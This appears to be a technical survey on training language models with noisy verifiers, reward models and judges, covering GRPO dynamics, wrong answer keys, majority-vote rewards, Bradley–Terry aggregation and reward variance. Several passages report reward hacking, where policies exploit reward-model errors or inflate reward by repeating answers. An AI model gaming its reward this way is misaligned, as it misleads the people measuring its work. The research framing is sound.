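This quantity, called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often. In the table above, the answer-matching rules have a $J$ of 0.90, AceMath-7B-RM 0.59, the language model 0.50 and RM-Mistral-7B 0.24. Subtracting the group's mean leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ turns it into $J/\sigma$.

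Rad and colleagues use this to follow $p$, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it changes over training time $t$ as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything to the right of the minus sign except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. Wrong answers become rarer when $J$ is positive, stay as common as they were when it is zero, and take over when it is negative. In this model any positive $J$ eventually leads to perfect accuracy, and noise affects only how long that takes. With a $J$ of 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps.

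A KL penalty changes the conclusion, because the pull towards the reference model then balances the push from the reward at some point short of perfect accuracy. A smaller $J$ moves that point closer to where the policy started. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a strictly lower accuracy under noisy rewards than under clean ones, so more training does not close the gap.

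### Testing the prediction

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to write Python programs. They corrupted the verdicts at fixed rates, used no KL penalty and ran every setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
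| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where it should. At a $J$ of 0.3, however, false positives cost more than false negatives, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. A model that solves 13% of problems would at first pass 74% of the time with the false positives and only 4% of the time with the false negatives. The standard deviations are 0.44 and 0.19, so each rare pass counts for more. Groups of eight weaken this effect, because at a 4% pass rate about 73% of groups contain no pass and teach nothing. (Late in training, the same equation favours the checker with no false negatives.)

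These runs ended after 1,410 steps, too soon to show whether the noisy runs would catch up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this by training two smaller Qwen models on school mathematics with false positives and false negatives in the reward, and increasing the number of answers sampled per question. The accuracy gap remained even with much more compute.

The best-known evidence that models can learn from noisy rewards comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They flipped the rewards for a random 40% of questions, so that every wrong answer to them earned 1 and every right answer 0. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from about 5% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flipping. Training failed when they flipped the rewards for 50% of questions, where $J$ is zero.

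A 40% flip rate gives a $J$ of only 0.2, which should make learning about five times slower, yet the model levelled off within 150 steps. This is apparently because most of the improvement needed very little information about which answers were right. When they rewarded the model only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking any answers, it peaked at 70.2% before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. The small loss at a 40% flip rate is therefore weak evidence that models can learn something difficult from such noisy verdicts.

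Other models fail much earlier than $J$ predicts. With 30% of questions flipped, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero on MATH-500, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability. Their training algorithm, PPO, may also have contributed, because it takes its baseline from a second model instead of the group. If the policy always gets a flipped question wrong, all its wrong answers earn rewards that GRPO would have cancelled.

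But Qwen models are not always more robust. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models on competition mathematics using a check with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a false-negative rate of 0.4. Qwen3-4B lost 27 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. Their set-up used a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty and no clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points.

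The effect of errors also depends on whether they hit single answers or whole groups. In a study by Plesner and colleagues, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, flipping 10% of verdicts individually led to a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected flips of single answers to do little harm. The difference probably arises from how GRPO compares answers within a group. When all the verdicts in a group are the same, flipping them all still leaves no training signal, whereas flipping just one creates a false signal.

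Naturally weak tests can also be fairly harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), training on MBPP's original tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that an inspection could have identified beforehand. But those programs did not become more common during training, which is expected when tests still separate good programs from bad ones on average.

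Yan and colleagues found that model judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while those with 92% or more improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean a $J$ of 0.62, and random errors at that rate should only slow learning. But a judge's errors usually follow patterns in the answers, and a policy can learn to trigger some of them, as discussed in a later section.

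### When the reference answer is wrong

A wrong entry in the answer key causes systematic errors, unlike a random flip. Suppose the key for the pencil question says 18, when the right answer is 8. Of the policy's eight answers, two are 8, three are 18 and three are something else. GRPO gives the three answers of 18 an advantage of +1.29 and pushes both right answers down with −0.77. Every right answer fails, so the false-negative rate for this question is 1 and $J$ cannot be above zero. Here $J$ is −0.5, because half of the wrong answers pass. The policy learns the wrong answer to this question, even though the average $J$ over the whole dataset may be well above zero.

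The harm depends on whether the policy ever gives the wrong answer listed in the key. If the key said 4,713, no answer would match, so every reward would be zero and the question would merely be wasted. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such a label inactive, and calls a label active if the policy can produce the matching answer. The most active labels match the model's own mistakes, because the model is already likely to make them. These labels also reward the same misconception each time the question comes up. In the experiment by Lv and colleagues, a flip rewarded every wrong answer to a question rather than one particular mistake. The 150 steps they reported covered at most a third of the questions, so few flips could be repeated.

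Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much wrong labels harm training. They started with supposedly wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier work had used as labels, and found that eight of a sample of 20 were correct. They checked the set with GPT-5 Pro, a second model and some manual inspection, removed 16.4% of it, and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

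The model satisfied the wrong labels easily, earning an average reward during training 149% higher than with correct labels, and its answers became less varied. Given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Smaller shares of wrong labels did proportionately less harm, starting at an average loss of 1.5 points across the benchmarks when 10% of labels were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports roughly compatible results from replacing reference answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of reference answers replaced, most results stayed close to those with clean labels, but Llama learned the false labels nearly as fast as the true ones.

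One of Zhu and Kang's results is harder to explain. When they replaced the labels with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started, even though such labels should rarely match an answer and so rarely produce a training signal. Chance matches may be responsible. In their groups of 16, a lone match gets an advantage of +3.87, so nearly all the training signal would have come from chance matches.

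Real errors also lowered models' scores. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of the reference entries. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version.

### Correcting for a faulty checker

Developers can use a checker's error rates to correct rewards as well as average pass rates, by rescaling each verdict:

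$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With $a$ at 0.2 and $b$ at 0.1, a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail −0.29. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But ordinary GRPO cancels this rescaling by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore use Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation without noise.

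They estimated the error rates on a fifth of the training data and report gains in every comparison. On school mathematics, with AceMath-7B-RM as the checker, Llama-3.2-1B gained the most, rising 6.7 points from 52.5% to 59.2%. Qwen3-0.6B gained about 2 points, and the gains on programs were between 0.1 and 1.5 points.

When all questions share one pair of error rates, though, the correction in Dr. GRPO only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which has the same effect as taking larger steps and weakening the KL penalty. That could be why the corrected Llama model, under light artificial noise, beat the model trained on clean rewards by 71.0% to 65.7%. The smaller gains may also be within the variation between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with the rescaling alone, which according to their algebra changes nothing, yet accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward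 model and rose by 0.8 with the other.

Cai and colleagues correct only for false negatives. They estimate the rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that, with artificial false negatives that depended on format, accuracy was 31.2% with the correction and 20.4% without it, but that the gain with real checkers was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang gave this method the true error rates, and it still did not help consistently when the labels were wrong, because such errors depend on the question and are not random. By contrast, *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* reports average gains of 3.6% to 3.9% on familiar benchmarks from a method called OLR, with between 10% and 90% of the labels wrong.

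A second check can change the verdicts. In Xu and colleagues' TinyV system, a small model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points from a similar combination, which increased training time by 25.7%. Another verifier, xVerify, classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

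The second checker must rarely accept wrong answers, because it rechecks every one that the rules have correctly rejected. Suppose the language model in the table of error rates rechecked every answer that the answer-matching rules rejected. If their errors were independent, false negatives would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%, but false positives would rise from zero to 33.6%, and $J$ would drop from 0.90 to 0.65. A second checker with the same false-negative rate would have to accept fewer than about 9% of wrong answers to improve on the rules alone. Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false-positive rate.

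For code, developers can write better tests. He et al. have a language model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs designed to defeat particular flawed solutions. They take the expected outputs from up to eight human-written solutions and keep a test only if the solutions agree. The share of passing programs that were correct was 11.2 percentage points higher than with existing tests, and the share of correct programs that passed was 11.0 points higher. Repairing only the worst tests can also help. In the MBPP study, fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

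### Random rewards that improve a model

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has a $J$ of zero, meaning it gives no information about the answers, so the gain must have had another source. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent competition.

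Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper bound, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, while a token at 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. Random rewards may therefore favour what the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which helps it on these problems.

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Chen and colleagues disagree with both explanations. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, report gains on models outside the Qwen family, and attribute the effect to the model's strength.

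These explanations can each be partly true, and the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. Wu and colleagues' new benchmark is the most direct test, because it removes memorised problems and random rewards then produce no gain. But it does not rule out that random updates also bring out useful habits. Zhu and Kang reject a related result from Shao and colleagues, that training on entirely wrong labels came within 5% of training on correct ones. In the set of wrong labels behind that result, 16.4% turned out to be unsuitable.

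The dispute affects much of the evidence on noisy checkers. Gupta and Joshi review 46 studies that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model, often on mathematics tests older than the model. If almost any reward raises Qwen's scores on these tests, a noisy checker will look better than it is.

### Majority vote in place of an answer key

When no reference answer exists, developers can treat the policy's most common answer as correct. Zuo and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. At the start of one of their runs, the most common answer was right only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. For example, if the policy gives eight wrong answers and only two match, those two are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly earn 0. The 92% is misleading, though, because GRPO learns from differences within the group, and here it makes only the two matching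 wrong answers more likely.

The method can work while the majority is usually right. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, though contamination is a concern with this test too. Longer training on more data tends to fail. Bingxiang He and colleagues tested rewards that came from the model itself and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, usually within about 1,000 steps. In one run with majority votes, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes the same pattern with 1,024 training problems. The policy can increase its reward just by giving the same answer more often, and once all its answers to a problem match, every advantage is zero, so the reward cannot correct a shared mistake.

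A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Lin and colleagues pooled results from three models and found that 21.6% of problems had become unsolvable and only 0.7% newly solvable, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose.

Gupta and Joshi say that a little outside checking helps a great deal. One system accepts the majority answer only if it can be proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Training this way gave an average score of 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with the true answers. In another study, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random.

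## Learning a reward model from comparisons

Most requests, such as a request for a short poem about a goldfish, have no answer that a program can check, so developers fit a reward model to verdicts from people or model judges. They usually ask for comparisons instead of ratings. A rating depends on how an annotator uses the scale, which can vary even for the same person. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Comparisons don't need a common scale, because a harsh judge and a generous one can still agree on which of two poems is better. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, which a comparison doesn't provide.

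### From choices to scores

Developers usually get that number from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability that an annotator prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. It predicts that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring answer when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula follows if an annotator's impression of an answer is its score plus random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

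The reward model itself is normally a language model with one extra layer. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the network reads the prompt and the answer together, and the extra layer turns its internal representation of the last token into a single score. During training the same network scores both answers in a pair, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

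where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen answer already scores 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If someone has reversed the label, the loss is 1.31. The reversed label also pulls harder on the scores. The strength of a pair's pull equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one. This is one reason why researchers have designed losses that limit the effect of wrong labels.

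Suppose 100 annotators compare two poems and 75 prefer the first. When the first poem's score is 1 higher than the second's, the 75 votes pull the scores apart with a total strength of about 20, and the other 25 pull them together with a strength of about 18. The two balance at a gap of about 1.10, where the predicted preference is exactly 75%. If all 100 annotators prefer the first poem, nothing pulls the scores together, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. This is partly why developers keep training short. Lambert says the most common practice is one pass through the data, but one pass is not always best. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained and compared reward models in *RewardBench 2*, and eight of the 18 leading models had gone through the data twice.

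### What a single score leaves out

The formula uses only differences, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Annotators also compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss would not change if the reward model added 5 to every poem about a goldfish and nothing to answers about tax. A score of 2 therefore does not mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another prompt with a score of 1. GRPO is unaffected, because it subtracts the average for each prompt. A filter that keeps the highest scores across all prompts is affected, and may favour a prompt only because its scores run high. (Outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled right or wrong, avoid this by predicting the probability that an answer is right.)

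Scores also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If a third of annotators rank three poems A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No three scores can reproduce these majorities. The best fit gives all three poems the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

The 75–25 split has at least two possible explanations. Every annotator may slightly prefer the first poem and choose it three times out of four, or three quarters of them may always want rhyme while the rest always dislike it. Both produce a reward gap of 1.10, but a policy that learns to write rhyming poems would please nearly everyone a little in the first case and annoy a quarter of its readers every time in the second.

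A comparison also does not record the reason for the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One annotator may put accuracy first, another may want a referral to a doctor, and a third may want to avoid alarming the user. Their choices do not show which principle each annotator applied, and give little guidance on how to judge a reworded reply. Buyl and colleagues found that fine-tuned reward models could closely match how people prioritise such principles, but that reinforcement learning did not necessarily pass those priorities on to the policy.

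### Pooled preferences follow a voting rule

A reward model trained on many people's choices has to combine them somehow, and the Bradley–Terry loss does so in a way that few developers choose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context: anything that affects a verdict but is not part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank answers by their Borda count:

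$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of verdicts that favour $a$ over $b$. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate, which ranks answers the same way as the long-established voting rule of that name.

A reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on what else the annotators saw. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and its fitted scores predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% do. B may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. If the developers had left C out of the data, however, A would have come first.

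The Borda count also gives little weight to how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Users gain 3.2 units on average when the chatbot mentions the grant, yet the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 points lower than leaving it out, because four in five users prefer the answer without it.

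If users could report their benefit in units, a reward model fitted to those ratings by least squares would learn the average benefit. But everyone would have to use the same scale, and developers turned to comparisons because that is difficult. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They prove that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, but that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. The voting rule also gives annotators who want to influence the result a reason to misreport their preferences.

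### Ways to keep the disagreement

The simplest alternative is a soft label. If evaluators prefer the first poem 75–25, developers train the reward model to predict 0.75 instead of recording a win for that poem. This keeps the model from treating a narrow majority as a unanimous one. However, Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model can represent the split only by narrowing the gap between the two poems' scores, so a difference in taste still looks like a small difference in quality.

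A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. One version gives each answer a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_i^2 + s_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread is meant to capture disagreement and other hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

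Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In the mean-and-variance version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness and 77% when it covered only harmlessness. When the researchers combined the two, it accounted for 53%. The drop revealed the conflict between the two instructions, even though the reward models had no labels showing which instruction applied to each pair.

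The researchers then checked which answers the reward models scored higher on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. They also tried scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted range instead of the mean. This more cautious score penalises answers that rate well by one standard and badly by the other.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
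|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious score | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With the cautious score, the list version preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model. Without the cautious score, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a policy on those models.

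Predicted variances are also hard to interpret, because comparisons don't determine their scale. A 75% preference fits a difference in means of 0.67 with a combined standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a difference of 6.7 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two pass marks, one low and one high, and labeling individual answers by which marks they clear. If the marks are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second, its mean must be 0 and its standard deviation 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

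Fang and colleagues report that both reward models and trained policies improved on four datasets where annotators often disagreed. But existing datasets rarely contain pass marks, so they derived them from other reward models or model judges. Part of the predicted variance may therefore reflect how hard those marks are to predict rather than how much people disagree.

Developers can also learn separate rewards for groups or individuals, using what they know about the annotators. A reward model given a student's family income could score answers that mention the Pell Grant higher if the grant would help that student. This turns hidden context into an input, but it requires records of which annotator made each comparison, and leaves fewer comparisons for each group. Developers must also decide which reward to use for a user they know nothing about.

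### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

Imagine a reward model that ranks a policy's four likeliest answers perfectly but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. After training subtracts the average, no answer has an advantage larger than 0.015, and the policy barely moves. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy:

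$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds for both the intended reward and the proxy.

Razin and colleagues first put all reward models on a common scale, because multiplying a model's scores by 10 would raise their variance a hundredfold. The important difference is then how each reward model spreads its scores. A wide margin between good answers and gibberish does not help train a policy that never writes gibberish.

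To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human preferences to supply the "true" reward. They trained five reward models, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy. They also made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's values without changing their order.

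| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with compressed gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the correlation with the increase in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 for a measure that averaged the two. These figures come from a handful of reward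 models, and the perfectly accurate one was built to score badly on variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and can then fall.

The table also shows why accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be misleading. Among the five trained reward models, the one trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's answers. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores only the policy's answers, so its mistakes on other models' answers have no direct effect. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's answers were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the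 reward. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy on the policy's answers, because both rise together across the five models.

A second experiment used four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and policies of up to 3 billion. The best reward model depended on which policy was being trained. One model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. The true reward did not rise to match because the model was also inaccurate.

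The main experiments used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which enlarges small gaps between rewards, including accidental ones. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge with 8 billion parameters that was highly accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly constant rewards within each GRPO group. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters preserved more variation and produced the best policy. The evidence on variation is limited because the researchers examined only eight groups of four answers per judge.

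### What benchmark scores predict

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, contains 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions and staying on topic. A sixth category, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, with a gap between right and wrong that exceeds the spread among the right answers. The best model in the published results averaged 84.1%. Other tests check calibration, or whether predictions made with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the best-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, though the correlation is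 imperfect.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts results depends on how developers use the model. Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on other tasks. They also used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they had been built from a different model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the finished model.

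The work on variance helps explain the difference. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Policy-gradient training also uses the distances between scores. Similarly, *RRC* (2026) reports that reward models that output their preference as text rank answers far better than ones that output a score, but improve reinforcement learning only marginally when developers convert those preferences into scores.

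Some ranking mistakes do little harm to training, and some even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring an answer too high usually does little damage if the score is still below the policy's average reward, because the answer still loses probability. To see how a mistake can help, suppose the best answer should get a reward of 1, a mediocre answer that the policy produces much more often should get 0.8, and all others should get −1. Under correct rewards, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives that answer −1, the policy moves directly towards the best one.

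Shang and colleagues used this to design a version of accuracy that ignores ranking errors when all the rejected answers score below the policy's average. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Those figures came from the training prompts, and scores on RewardBench 2 were much less predictive.

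Benchmarks can predict policy quality better when they match the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares 17 reward models by training a policy with each. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while accuracy on the study's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark correlates more strongly with policy quality than other benchmarks do when the goal is to satisfy individual preferences.

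Judges with nearly identical benchmark scores can produce very different policies. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two model judges that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, then used each to train the same starting policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. The researchers link the collapse to a judge that often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

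Measuring a reward model on the policy's answers throughout training avoids much of this guesswork, but it requires true verdicts on those answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used an answer key to check all 25,600 answers in each run. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.074 for its new reward and 0.141 for a standard model judge. The new reward also ranked answers within a group better. The trained policy gained less than these figures suggest. In most groups, neither reward gave the policy much usable signal, so the better ranking affected only a minority of updates.

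## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics and model judges

A standard reward model scores an answer without giving a reason, and developers can change which answers it scores highly only by training it on different comparisons. A language model judge can follow written instructions, so developers can tell it what a good answer should contain. But the judge replies in text, and reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward.

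### From the judge's reply to a reward

The simplest way to score an open-ended answer is to ask a model judge for a number. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes this method as a baseline. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rates each answer from 1 to 10, and a program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Ratings this coarse can easily tie, and a group of answers with the same rating gives GRPO no training signal. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a finer version, in which the judge scores the same answer 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100 and the reward uses the average.

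Developers who can see the judge's token probabilities can get a graded verdict from a single reply. Suppose the judge must write "A" or "B" and gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. The natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.39, measures the strength of the preference on the same scale as the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) uses this margin to measure how far a set of criteria moves a judge towards the right verdict.

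A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a verdict, usually a choice between two answers. That choice must then be converted into a reward. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the policy write one baseline answer by always taking the most probable token. The judge compares each sampled answer with the baseline twice, once in each order. A sampled answer earns 1 for winning both comparisons, 0.5 for winning one and 0 for winning neither. A judge that always picked the first answer would give every sample 0.5, so its position bias would cancel out.

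The remaining method is to have the judge apply a weighted rubric.

### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of written criteria as rewards back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic wrote a short list of principles about harmful behaviour that applied to every prompt, and a language model used them to compare pairs of answers. Anthropic used the model's probabilities for the two answers as soft labels to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train the policy.

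Later judge models write a critique before giving a verdict. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GenRM, DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 as examples and explains a weakness in how developers usually train them. The judge is rewarded when its verdict matches a known preference. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time, and training then reinforces the critique that preceded it, regardless of the critique's quality. Lai and colleagues had earlier linked a policy's collapse to a judge with this fault.

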